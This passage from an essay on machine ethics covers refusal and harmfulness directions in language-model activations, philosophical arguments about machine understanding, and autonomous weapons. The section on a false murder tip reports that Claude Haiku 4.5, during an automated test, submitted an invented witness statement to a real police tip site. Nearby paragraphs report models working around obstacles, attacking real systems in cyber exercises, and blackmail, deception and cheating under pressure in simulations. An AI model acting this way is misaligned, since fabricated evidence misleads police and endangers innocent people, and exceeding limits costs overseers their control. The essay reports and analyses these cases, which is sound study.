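Omission bias is easier to defend than the bias towards "no", because many people share Ross's view that harming is worse than failing to help. Omission bias could still cause harm in a job like EthEl's, where a patient may suffer if the machine does nothing. Both biases are evidence against guidance, at least in dilemmas close enough for wording to change the answer, but they don't show that the models failed to recognise the harms on each side.

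The models that Cheung and colleagues tested are now several generations old. The eight models in *A Scalable Approach* were steadier when researchers added irrelevant details, but that test covered lists of moral features, so it doesn't show whether newer models still tend to answer "no" when they have to give a verdict.

### Is "harmful" different from "refuse" inside a model?

Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. A model might refuse because it represents the request as harmful, or certain words might trigger a refusal directly, even when the request is harmless. Researchers try to distinguish these by examining activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

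The usual method, which *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) follows, is to run the model on many harmful and many harmless prompts and average the activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

*d* = (*μ*harmful − *μ*harmless) / length of that difference

Here *μ* is each group's average list of activations. To score a new prompt, the researchers measure how far its activations lie along *d*.

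Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives *d* = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless average scores 1.4. A new prompt with activations (3, 3) scores 4.2, slightly above the midpoint of 3.9, so it falls on the harmful side.

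Researchers can also add a direction to the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that adding a "refusal direction" could make models refuse harmless instructions. The study counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and it scored the harmfulness of the response separately. On its own, this finding fit the smoke alarm theory, since researchers could trigger a refusal without a harmful request.

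In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported that a model's activations have a direction for harmfulness separate from the one for refusal. Pushing the activations along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without changing its judgement of whether the request was harmful, while pushing them along the harmfulness direction could make it treat a harmless request as harmful. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found that models represent harmfulness and refusal partly separately over the course of a conversation.

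If representing harm and acting on it are separate, a model can represent a request as harmful and still help with it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* concludes that this happens in languages for which models have little training text. The study used 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each language. When the models failed to refuse harmful prompts, their activations still carried the information that the prompts were harmful, so the study attributes the failures to the step between representing harm and acting on it.

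This is some of the best evidence that labelling and guidance can each occur without the other in one machine, and it doesn't rely on anything the model writes about itself. But the direction may partly reflect the topic or tone of a prompt. "How do I kill a frozen program?" is harmless despite the violent verb, while "How do I get my grandmother to sign this without reading it?" is a harmful request with no violent words. A direction derived from more obvious examples might misclassify both. The prompts are also all requests for dangerous help, which is a narrow kind of harm. A model could represent it clearly and still fail to recognize that turning down a radiator will hurt someone. The work also provides no evidence about whether the machine feels anything, because a number can encode harm either way.

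### A false tip about a murder

The studies so far used prompts that researchers had written, and nobody could get hurt. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the AI company Anthropic's smaller models, submitted an invented witness statement to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about real killings. Anthropic was running an automated test at the time.

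Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's report, which described the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or submit "anything destructive", but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe the killer. It asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

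Nobody at the police department read the tip at the time. Anthropic discovered it on September 28. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers found it in the site's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it in October. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the tip had been there for 81 days before the police knew about it.

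Anthropic's list of prohibitions worked like the stored rules in a governor, and it did not stop the tip. Most people would have understood "anything destructive" to cover a false sighting in a murder case, which could send detectives after an innocent man or raise a family's hopes for nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* states that the company trained the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. If someone had asked the model whether inventing a witness was wrong, it would almost certainly have said yes.

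What the incident shows about Claude's understanding depends on whether Claude thought the site was real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the incident among cases of submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic tentatively believes Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, though it says this view might change. If so, Claude treated the form much as a web designer treats a mock-up when typing "Jane Doe" into it.

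The most detailed press accounts of the report quote the tip, but they don't quote any reasoning in which the model considered whether anyone would read it. The other clues are ambiguous. The tip looks like a sample because a real witness who wanted a call would have left a number, but the model may have left the fields empty because of the rule against entering personal data. The model had some reason to think the site was live, since the rules against buying things and creating accounts would have had little point on fake pages.

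Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour in earlier tests is also of limited help. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a system card passage about scenarios meant to tempt the model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. It may have assumed it was being tested in July too, though a tip form on a public website is far more ordinary than those scenarios.

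If the model believed the site was fake, it was wrong about who would receive its words, which is a failure of prediction. If it knew the police would receive the tip, it didn't act on its knowledge that false evidence is harmful, which is a failure of guidance. It may also never have considered whether the site was real. That would be a failure of guidance too, because it didn't use knowledge it had, and perhaps the most worrying one for a machine that works unsupervised, since nobody will be there to prompt it. The published evidence doesn't show which of these happened.

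Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This doesn't fit the tip very well, since nothing had blocked the model. A mistaken prediction better explains what happened in a related test that Novaknown describes. Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but Claude submitted them several times because it expected another confirmation page.

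Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported cybersecurity incidents in which its models attacked real systems during exercises. Some of these incidents provide better evidence of what the models believed. In one, according to SecurityWeek, 87% of the model's reasoning treated its targets as part of the exercise, and 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to an outsider. That model seems to have been badly wrong about the facts. Anthropic said this kind of behaviour had changed considerably in the models it trained afterwards.

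But being right about the facts may not be enough. In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic edited the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. This is stronger evidence of a failure of guidance than the police tip, because the model had stated the danger. The model may still have thought a simulation more likely, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also reports that the models tried to stop in some of the incidents.

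### The man in the Chinese room

Suppose a later model passed all these tests, labelling and predicting harm correctly and always acting on what it knew. The philosopher John Searle would still have said that running the right program was not enough for it to understand anything. In a thought experiment he published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules specify and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.

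One of the notes might come from a mother whose child has drunk bleach. The room returns sound first-aid advice, but the man has no idea that a child is in danger. Searle argued that a computer, like the man, only manipulates symbols according to their form. If doing so doesn't make the man understand Chinese, running a program can't be enough to make a computer understand it.

A common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room, and the whole system of man, book and boxes understands Chinese. In the same way, a brain can understand English although none of its cells does. Searle responded that if the man memorised the book and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

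Defenders of the systems reply answer that when the man says he understands nothing, he is reporting only what he, the English speaker, understands. The program he has memorised might support an understanding of Chinese that he has no access to. This sounds absurd, but our intuitions may be a poor guide to what such a process could understand, since a person following the steps of a modern language model by hand would need far longer than a lifetime to produce one sentence.

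According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with the world. If the program were put in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "bleach" would be connected to actual bottles of bleach. Searle answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. The man would process them without knowing that they came from cameras or that his output moved the robot's arms.

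The robot reply is more successful as a point about prediction. A machine that can look at the bottle might notice that it contains diluted cleaning fluid and advise the mother accordingly. But the reply doesn't undermine Searle's argument, because he had already granted that the room could give perfect answers. Evidence about activations doesn't undermine it either, because a harmfulness direction is one more step in a computation, and the argument applies to every computation.

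That generality also limits what the argument shows. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so the thought experiment can't show that a machine without understanding will label or predict harm badly. The mother gets the same advice from the room as from a person. The room's lack of understanding should matter to her only if it would lead to different advice in a more unusual case, or if she wants somebody to be worried about her child.

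### Can something that feels nothing understand pain?

Another argument starts from the second of those wishes. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, borrows the philosopher's zombie, an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. She argues that algorithms are moral zombies of a kind, because they can function like moral agents although nothing matters to them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

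1. To be morally responsible, an agent must understand what its actions mean for others.
2. To understand what it means to inflict pain, one must have felt pain.
3. Algorithms feel nothing, so they lack this understanding.
4. Something that can't feel can't value anything, and something that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz writes that the "values" of such an algorithm are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for the weight of each. That is a fair description of the duties in MedEthEx and the necessity scores in Arkin's governor.

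The second step is too strong as it stands. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. A woman with this condition can learn that breaking someone's arm hurts them, and we wouldn't excuse her for breaking one. Véliz could reply that the woman has felt fear, grief and disappointment, and can use them to understand what pain is like for others. The requirement would then be some experience of suffering, and a machine that feels nothing would still not meet it.

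It isn't obvious what that experience contributes. It might provide information, though an anaesthetist who has never had surgery can judge a patient's distress from pulse and blood pressure, often better than a relative who has been through the same operation. Experience often supplies a motive, since people who remember being cold are more likely to check on a neighbour in January, but it doesn't do so reliably. Torturers know what pain is and use that knowledge, and the sociopath in Purves and colleagues' story presumably feels pain himself without seeing anyone else's as a reason to stop. Experience is therefore not enough to produce guidance. It is harder to say whether it is necessary, but a machine that protected people dependably for years without feeling anything would be good evidence that it isn't.

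The fourth step depends on what valuing means. If valuing something means consistently giving up other goals to protect it, the heating program values the old man's health when it raises the gas bill to keep him well. If it means minding when the thing is lost, only a being with feelings can do it. Véliz's argument needs the second meaning, which many people would accept, but that meaning makes the fourth step nearly true by definition.

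Even if all five steps are right, they only support a conclusion about responsibility. The Andersons could accept that conclusion and still build a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, because they never claimed anyone could blame it. Véliz's argument has more force once something has gone wrong. The Philadelphia police could complain to Anthropic about the false tip, but an apology from Claude Haiku 4.5 would have meant little to the victim's family if the model had never cared about anything.

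The third step is the one that new evidence might bear on. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found emotion-like internal states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These states influenced the model's behavior and contributed to blackmail, deception and cheating in simulations that put it under pressure. This is evidence about how the states function, since a state can have some of the effects that desperation has in people, such as making cheating more likely, without the machine feeling desperate. The finding also counts against the hope that emotions would make machines kinder, because these states made the model behave worse.

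Asking the model whether it suffers wouldn't show whether it does. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about pain, so a model that felt nothing could still describe suffering movingly. A model that did feel something might deny it if its developers had trained it to.

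## Would weapons with built-in moral limits spare more civilians than soldiers do?

Arkin's case for autonomous weapons doesn't depend on whether a machine can feel or understand anything. He compares what a weapon would do with what soldiers do, and thinks the weapon could eventually harm fewer civilians. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues roughly as follows:

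1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and better laws and training haven't stopped them.
2. Fear, anger, frustration and the wish for revenge cause many of these violations.
3. A robot doesn't have to protect itself or have emotions, so it can hold its fire when it isn't sure who somebody is.
4. In a narrow mission, a robot can follow the law with only a small part of human morality.
5. Therefore, in such missions, robots could eventually follow the law better than soldiers do, which would save civilian lives.

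If robots can do this, he adds, armies may even have a moral duty to use them.

The best part of the argument is that an army can accept losing a robot. Suppose a car drives towards a checkpoint at night without slowing down. A soldier has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a civilian who missed the sign, and could die by waiting. A robot could let the car reach it, and if the car exploded, the army would lose a machine. But this works only if nobody is near the robot. Arkin also wants robots to work alongside soldiers, who would be in danger while the robot waited.

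The point about emotions is weaker. *Crimes of Dispassion* points out that some of the most destructive episodes in modern history, including colonial warfare, ethnic cleansing and genocide, involved systematic violence. Arkin's own list of reasons people kill civilians includes profit, strategic usefulness and forcing a population to obey. Leaders can act on those reasons calmly, and a weapon's moral limits would restrain them only if they left the limits switched on.

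### What the 2006 survey measured

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines took part. Arkin quotes these results, among others:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
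| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary. More than a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents.

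These answers are disturbing, but they don't measure how often soldiers unlawfully killed civilians, which is the rate a weapon would have to improve on. Most of the questions in the table are about attitudes or about what people would do. Someone who "did not agree" that he would report a comrade may have been unsure. The 10% figure for admitted mistreatment may be too low, since people tend to hide misconduct, but it also counts breaking a door as well as beating someone.

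Reed and Jones (2013), in *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making*, point out that there is nothing to compare the team's results with, because the team had never asked about ethics before and found no suitable questions in earlier research. They also note that the team's remedy was more ethics training. If training works, Arkin's robots would have to do better than well-trained soldiers, not just the soldiers of 2006.

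The survey also comes from a kind of war in which Arkin doesn't want robots used. American troops in Iraq were fighting insurgents who looked like civilians. He recommends robots for wars between states, where soldiers may behave better, so a robot may have less room to improve on their conduct.

Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which all the men in heavy combat, and a third of those in moderate combat, had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of non-combatants. These figures include witnesses as well as killers, so one murder watched by thirty men would add thirty-one men to the count.

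### How could anyone show the benefit?

Arkin doesn't think armies should deploy these weapons yet. He would limit them to narrow missions in wars between states, where they would work alongside soldiers. He also supported a United Nations rapporteur's call for a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He expected success, but "not soon and not easily". In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he estimated that the use of ethical autonomy in battle was "a decade or two away".

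Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, is more confident. He argues that autonomous weapons can make the use of force more ethical if designers build in suitable controls and the operators are experienced and know the law. He thinks a ban would be counterproductive.

An army could test the claim without letting a machine shoot anyone. Soldiers could carry the machine's sensors and software on real missions while it recorded whom it would have attacked, and investigators could later compare those records with what they learned about the people involved. This would take many missions, because for testers to be 95% confident that the machine mistakes fewer than one civilian in 1,000 for a fighter, it would have to classify about 3,000 civilians without a mistake. The civilians and conditions in the test would also have to resemble those the machine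 would meet in use, since a machine that correctly identified 3,000 farmers in daylight might still mistake civilians for fighters in a dark house.

CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US military, recommended that diplomats focus on whether autonomous weapons reduce mistaken attacks, rather than on how much control people have over each one. That seems a sensible test, but it should account for the number of attacks. Suppose soldiers kill five civilians in every 100 attacks and autonomous weapons kill three. If commanders attack three times as often because no soldiers are at risk, the weapons will kill nine civilians for every five that soldiers would have killed.

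### Can machines tell civilians from fighters?

Arkin accepts that it is still very hard to build machines that can recognise targets on the battlefield, or people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. There seem to be no published field data on how often autonomous weapons mistake civilians for fighters, or on how often soldiers do so in comparable missions. Without both figures, nobody can make the comparison his argument depends on.

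Some weapons avoid the problem of telling fighters from civilians by attacking only objects. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims guns at them. Bullfrog has to tell drones from birds, which is much easier.

For missions that involve people, designers can write cautious rules. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives a language model ten rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint. The model may not use violent force unless sensors confirm hostile intent. If non-combatants might be present, it may only observe and report. If someone's intent is ambiguous, it must keep monitoring defensively. Unlike Arkin's governor, which an operator can override,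 this system must put the rules above an operator's instructions.

This is close to what Arkin means by bounded morality, and a machine that reliably followed these rules might well spare the father who missed the sign. But the rules don't specify how a sensor could confirm intent. A strict reading would leave the system watching nearly everyone, and fighters could protect themselves by bringing a civilian along. Commanders would then have a reason to relax the rules, which would take away much of the civilians' protection.

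### What have autonomous drones done in Ukraine?

The best-documented recent attacks used much cruder weapons. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a test about two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones, with targets identified by AI, hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

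If that description is accurate, civilians' protection came mostly from the soldiers who chose the area. Choosing an area this way can be lawful and even careful, if the soldiers know that only enemy troops are there. But it isn't evidence that the drones could have recognised a civilian who walked into the field.

On July 6, 2026, Russian forces sent a drone to attack a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that the drone's software had learned to identify propane tanks and chose them as the target. The drone missed, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people sheltering nearby. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antenna. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia doesn't sell this computer in Russia, though buyers can get one through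 resale markets.

The drone may have identified the propane tanks correctly. Better recognition of tanks would not have saved the three people, because the drone also needed a way to detect people nearby and call off the attack. Somebody had also decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station, and the ability to call off the attack would have helped only if the people who sent the drone wanted it to have that ability.

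Neither attack is a fair test of Arkin's proposal, since there is no indication that these drones carried anything like an ethical governor. But the attacks do show that his moratorium has failed, because armies are already using weapons that choose their own targets and haven't waited for anyone to show that civilians would be safer.

### How well do language models choose targets?

Researchers have published more results for language models, which armies are considering using to plan attacks. The models usually refuse openly criminal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 prompts designed to draw out violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts.

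Language models did worse when nobody pointed out the crime. In each simulation in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, one model played six countries in a crisis that lasted 14 turns. It chose from 30 actions, including strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and three other civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o ordered 1.50 and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90. These strikes were rare, since the six countries could take up to 252 actions in total. But the list of actions labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the models can't have mistaken it for something else.

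Knowing the rules is not enough either. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law and ethics, and the models' average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm isn't excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A commander would already know that. The difficulty is in judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which the test doesn't cover.

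Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested judgement more directly. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and asked nine models what to do. Whenever a legal constraint applied, they checked whether the model's plan complied with it:

| Models | Plans that complied |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85.0% to 92.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
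| Three small models | 31.0% to 38.5% |
| The same small models, heavily compressed | 7.5% to 14.5% |

The small models matter because a weapon that loses contact with its base has to carry its software on board. These models ran on a gaming laptop, often recommended strikes on hospitals or civilian areas, and took about half a minute to decide. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, broke the law in 8% of cases where a constraint applied. Across all the models, disproportionate force made up 38% of violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. Models that complied less often also recognised fewer of the constraints, which suggests that violations usually happened because a model failed to recognise the constraint.

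The results give some support to Arkin's conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 out of 1 for the quality of its decisions in wars between states but 0.81 in insurgencies, and 0.94 in open country but 0.80 in towns. The other models showed the same pattern. However, these scores measure tactics, not compliance with the law.

Three of the nine language models tested also graded the answers, using checklists from military lawyers. Li and colleagues compared the models only with one another, so an army officer might have scored higher or lower than 92%. Companies have released stronger models since. The scenarios were written descriptions, whereas a weapon has to detect what is happening through its sensors.

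### When every report points the same way

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as a soldier. In August 2009, his platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, for twenty hours. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and getting closer. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

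Ramos had well-trained men, air support and several sources of information, and he was still wrong about the facts. The victims were fellow soldiers, but the same mistake could have killed civilians. Arkin's argument is mainly about soldiers who act from rage or ignore the rules, and Ramos doesn't describe anyone doing either.

A robot that received the same reports might have fired too. If snipers and gunners each misidentify people one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong only one time in 100. But if both teams are watching the same ridge and expect the enemy to appear there, one false expectation can mislead them both, and the chance that both are wrong may be closer to one in ten. A machine that counted the second report as independent evidence would also be overconfident.

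Ramos concludes that machines should inform the decision to kill in ground combat but never make it. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers consider the context and infer what the child intends. Ramos writes that a computer only compares the scene with patterns it has learned, and he doesn't think more data or computing power will change this.

That is a stronger conclusion than his story supports. His men also inferred what they were looking at, and they got it wrong. Current AI models can often suggest several explanations for an ambiguous scene, though nobody has shown that they do so reliably in combat. A person's clearest advantage is the ability to question the orders and the evidence together. A soldier might notice that the "enemy" is moving like his own side and ask for a radio check that no procedure requires. Ramos had that ability,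 but after twenty hours of fighting it didn't prevent the mistake.

Ramos partly agrees with Arkin. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in other uncluttered places, which are narrow domains in Arkin's sense. They disagree about room clearing. Arkin includes it among the missions suitable for bounded morality, but Ramos wants to exclude machines from such close, chaotic fighting.

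### What if soldiers had better software?

Ramos thinks that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. This suggests comparing robots with soldiers who have similar technology, rather than with unaided soldiers, because soldiers could have most of the advantages that Arkin claims for robots. They could use the same sensors and software for combining reports. If they operated an armed vehicle from a safe distance, they could also wait without risking their lives. An engineer could even put an ethical governor between the operator's trigger and the gun.

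Compared with that arrangement, letting the machine choose its own targets would help mainly when the enemy jams the radio link or a person can't react in time. Those are important military advantages, but they don't give us reason to expect fewer civilian deaths.

Fighting from a distance also carries risks. Arkin worries about "numbed killing" by drone operators far from their targets. Reed and Jones cite the philosopher John Sullins, who argued that removing soldiers from combat tends to increase unethical behaviour because it makes morally relevant information harder to get.

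Reed helped develop an early example of advisory software, which he and Jones call the Metric of Evil. The US Army funded it to help commanders compare two plans. For each plan, the program adds up the expected harms:

Evil = Σ (*n*ᵈ × *m*ᶠ × *w*)

Here *n* is the amount of one kind of harm, such as the number of civilians killed, and *w* is the weight given to that kind. The number *m* depends on whether the harm is intended or only foreseen, and *f* controls how much that difference matters. If *d* is less than 1, each additional death adds less than the one before.

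To set these numbers, the developers asked 35 experts, 20 of them from the Army, to compare actions from four historical cases. They then adjusted the program until it agreed with the experts as often as possible. In the version that agreed most often, civilian deaths had 90% of the weight and *d* was 0.5. Missing or captured people had the other 10%, while wounded civilians and destroyed hospitals had no weight.

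Suppose one plan would kill two civilians and another would kill one and wound 200. If all the harm is foreseen but not intended, the program counts the deaths as √2 (about 1.4) in the first plan and 1 in the second, so it ranks the second as better. It would also treat 100 deaths as only ten times as bad as one. Reed and Jones warn against drawing general conclusions from four cases. They add that the program only ranks plans, so the better of two could still be a crime, and that it gives no reasons a commander could check. Some users would ignore it and others would trust it uncritically. When they wrote, nobody had tested such software in the field.

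The closest thing to field evidence is discouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), produced for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose when the AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that the AI had reduced that harm. The version published by The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), adds that there is no evidence of more accurate targeting. The increase doesn't prove that the software caused the deaths, because more frequent strikes or looser rules could have had the same effect. People were still choosing the targets, so this is evidence about advisory software, not autonomous weapons.

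People can misjudge a situation even when the correct information is on the screen. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Arkin blames the shootdown partly on "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. A governor that could block the launch might have helped more than another display, provided that its rules covered airliners.

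### Would better results settle the matter?

A sentry robot could be objectionable even if trials showed that it killed half as many civilians as human guards did. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people. One reason to agree is that people sometimes show more restraint than the rules require. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed, holding up his trousers, though the shot would have been lawful. Arkin's governor could not have made that choice if a rule of engagement had required it to fire.

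Robert Sparrow's objection is about respect for the people a weapon targets, including enemy soldiers. Skerker and colleagues summarise it along these lines:

1. To fight justly, an attacker must relate to the target as a person and acknowledge whatever makes that person a legitimate target.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects someone, the weapon can't do this, and the person who launched it hasn't done it either.
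3. Therefore nobody really decides whether the target should live or die, and killing someone in this way is profoundly disrespectful.

Sparrow takes the first step from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He concludes that such weapons may be evil in themselves, however accurate they are.

Skerker and colleagues share Sparrow's unease but think the argument fails. They doubt that a weapon can break the relationship between attacker and target unless it is a full moral agent, and a full moral agent could have that relationship with the target itself. Weapons that people usually call evil in themselves, such as poison gas, cause needless suffering, but an accurate robot need not. Two of the three had also argued that a weapon that spared every civilian would show great respect for civilians. Sparrow answers that this respect doesn't cancel the disrespect to the people it kills.

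### The martial contract

Skerker and colleagues offer a different explanation of what is wrong, based on why soldiers may kill each other at all. Normally everyone has a right not to be killed. Their argument is that soldiers give up part of this right under a "martial contract":

1. People who join an army can be treated as giving enemy soldiers permission to attack them within the rules of war, in return for the same permission.
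2. Only someone who can have moral duties can receive such a permission, and this requires an understanding of the value of human life.
3. A machine can't understand that value, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die.
4. Soldiers therefore can't give a machine permission to kill them, and an enemy officer can't pass his own permission on to it.
5. Therefore, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers wrongs them, even if it attacks only lawful targets.

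They compare the officer to an accountant. A client who lets an accountant see her financial records hasn't given him permission to send them to another firm. Similarly, they argue, civilians can be treated as accepting some risk of accidental death, but only from attackers who understand what a death means.

One could raise the same worry about long-range weapons, since a missile officer on a submarine never sees the people he kills and may feel nothing when he launches. Skerker and colleagues answer that he still chooses the target and can think about the seriousness of what he is doing, whether or not he does. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon has handed the choice of target over to the weapon.

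This answer works for a missile aimed at a particular building, but less well for torpedoes and mines that attack any submarine that comes within range. Their users don't choose a particular target either, but they can think just as seriously about whom the weapon might kill. An officer who sends a robot to guard a closed strip of land can do the same.

Skerker and colleagues also concede that a simple autonomous weapon is only a tool, and that the person who uses it does the killing. Their argument is about sophisticated future weapons that can follow the rules of war at least as well as soldiers, so it may not apply to a machine with very narrow rules, the kind Arkin recommends for now. The argument also implies that making a weapon more careful could make it more objectionable, as with the landmine that spares children.

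The contract is also open to question. Nobody signs it, so the argument depends on what soldiers could reasonably accept. A soldier who expected to surrender might rather face a machine that always recognised a white flag than a frightened nineteen-year-old who might not. Skerker and colleagues would reply that he can't give a machine permission, whatever he prefers. But he might give the enemy officer permission to use any weapon that follows the rules. It isn't clear why he couldn't do this if he can accept being killed by a mine.

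They don't claim that their objection outweighs the lives a better weapon might save. If a robot halved civilian deaths, an army would need a very strong reason not to use it, and the wrong done to enemy soldiers who were lawful targets anyway probably wouldn't be strong enough. No army faces that choice yet, because nobody has shown that such a robot exists.

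## What do the rules for autonomous weapons require, and who answers for mistakes?

Even a robot that killed half as many civilians as soldiers do would sometimes kill the wrong people. When a soldier kills the wrong person, investigators can ask him what he saw, and a court can punish him if he committed a crime. It is less clear who should answer for the deaths when a robot chose the target.

### The responsibility gap

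Robert Sparrow raised this problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). He had in mind future weapons with something like beliefs and values, which would choose their own targets and sometimes surprise the people who built them. Suppose such a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow's argument is roughly this:

1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly take the blame for each wrongful killing.
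2. The programmers can't fairly take it, because they built the machine to make choices that they couldn't predict or control.
3. The commander can't either, because his orders didn't determine whom the machine would attack.
4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly take the blame, and armies should not use such weapons.

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that Sparrow thinks an army would be unjust to both the commanding officer and the victims if it simply named the officer as the person responsible.

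The problem is usually called the "responsibility gap", a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He was concerned with machines that learn, because their operators may no longer be able to predict what the machines will do.

The second and third steps hold only if everyone did their job properly. Programmers who hid a known fault would be to blame in the ordinary way, and so would a commander who ignored a warning about it.

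### Can commanders take the blame?

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman thinks the ordinary morality of war can already assign the blame. Sparrow assumes that if an agent kills for its own ends, nobody else is responsible. Schieman replies that by that standard no soldier has ever acted autonomously, because soldiers kill for the ends of a political community. Soldiers and their commanders always share responsibility for what the soldiers do.

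Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who left his post in rural Iraq with three others to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record so that he could enlist. He had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill. He wrote "None other than killing Iraqis" on a form that asked about his interests. Schieman blames Green fully, but also blames the superiors who kept him on duty despite overwhelming evidence that he was unfit to serve.

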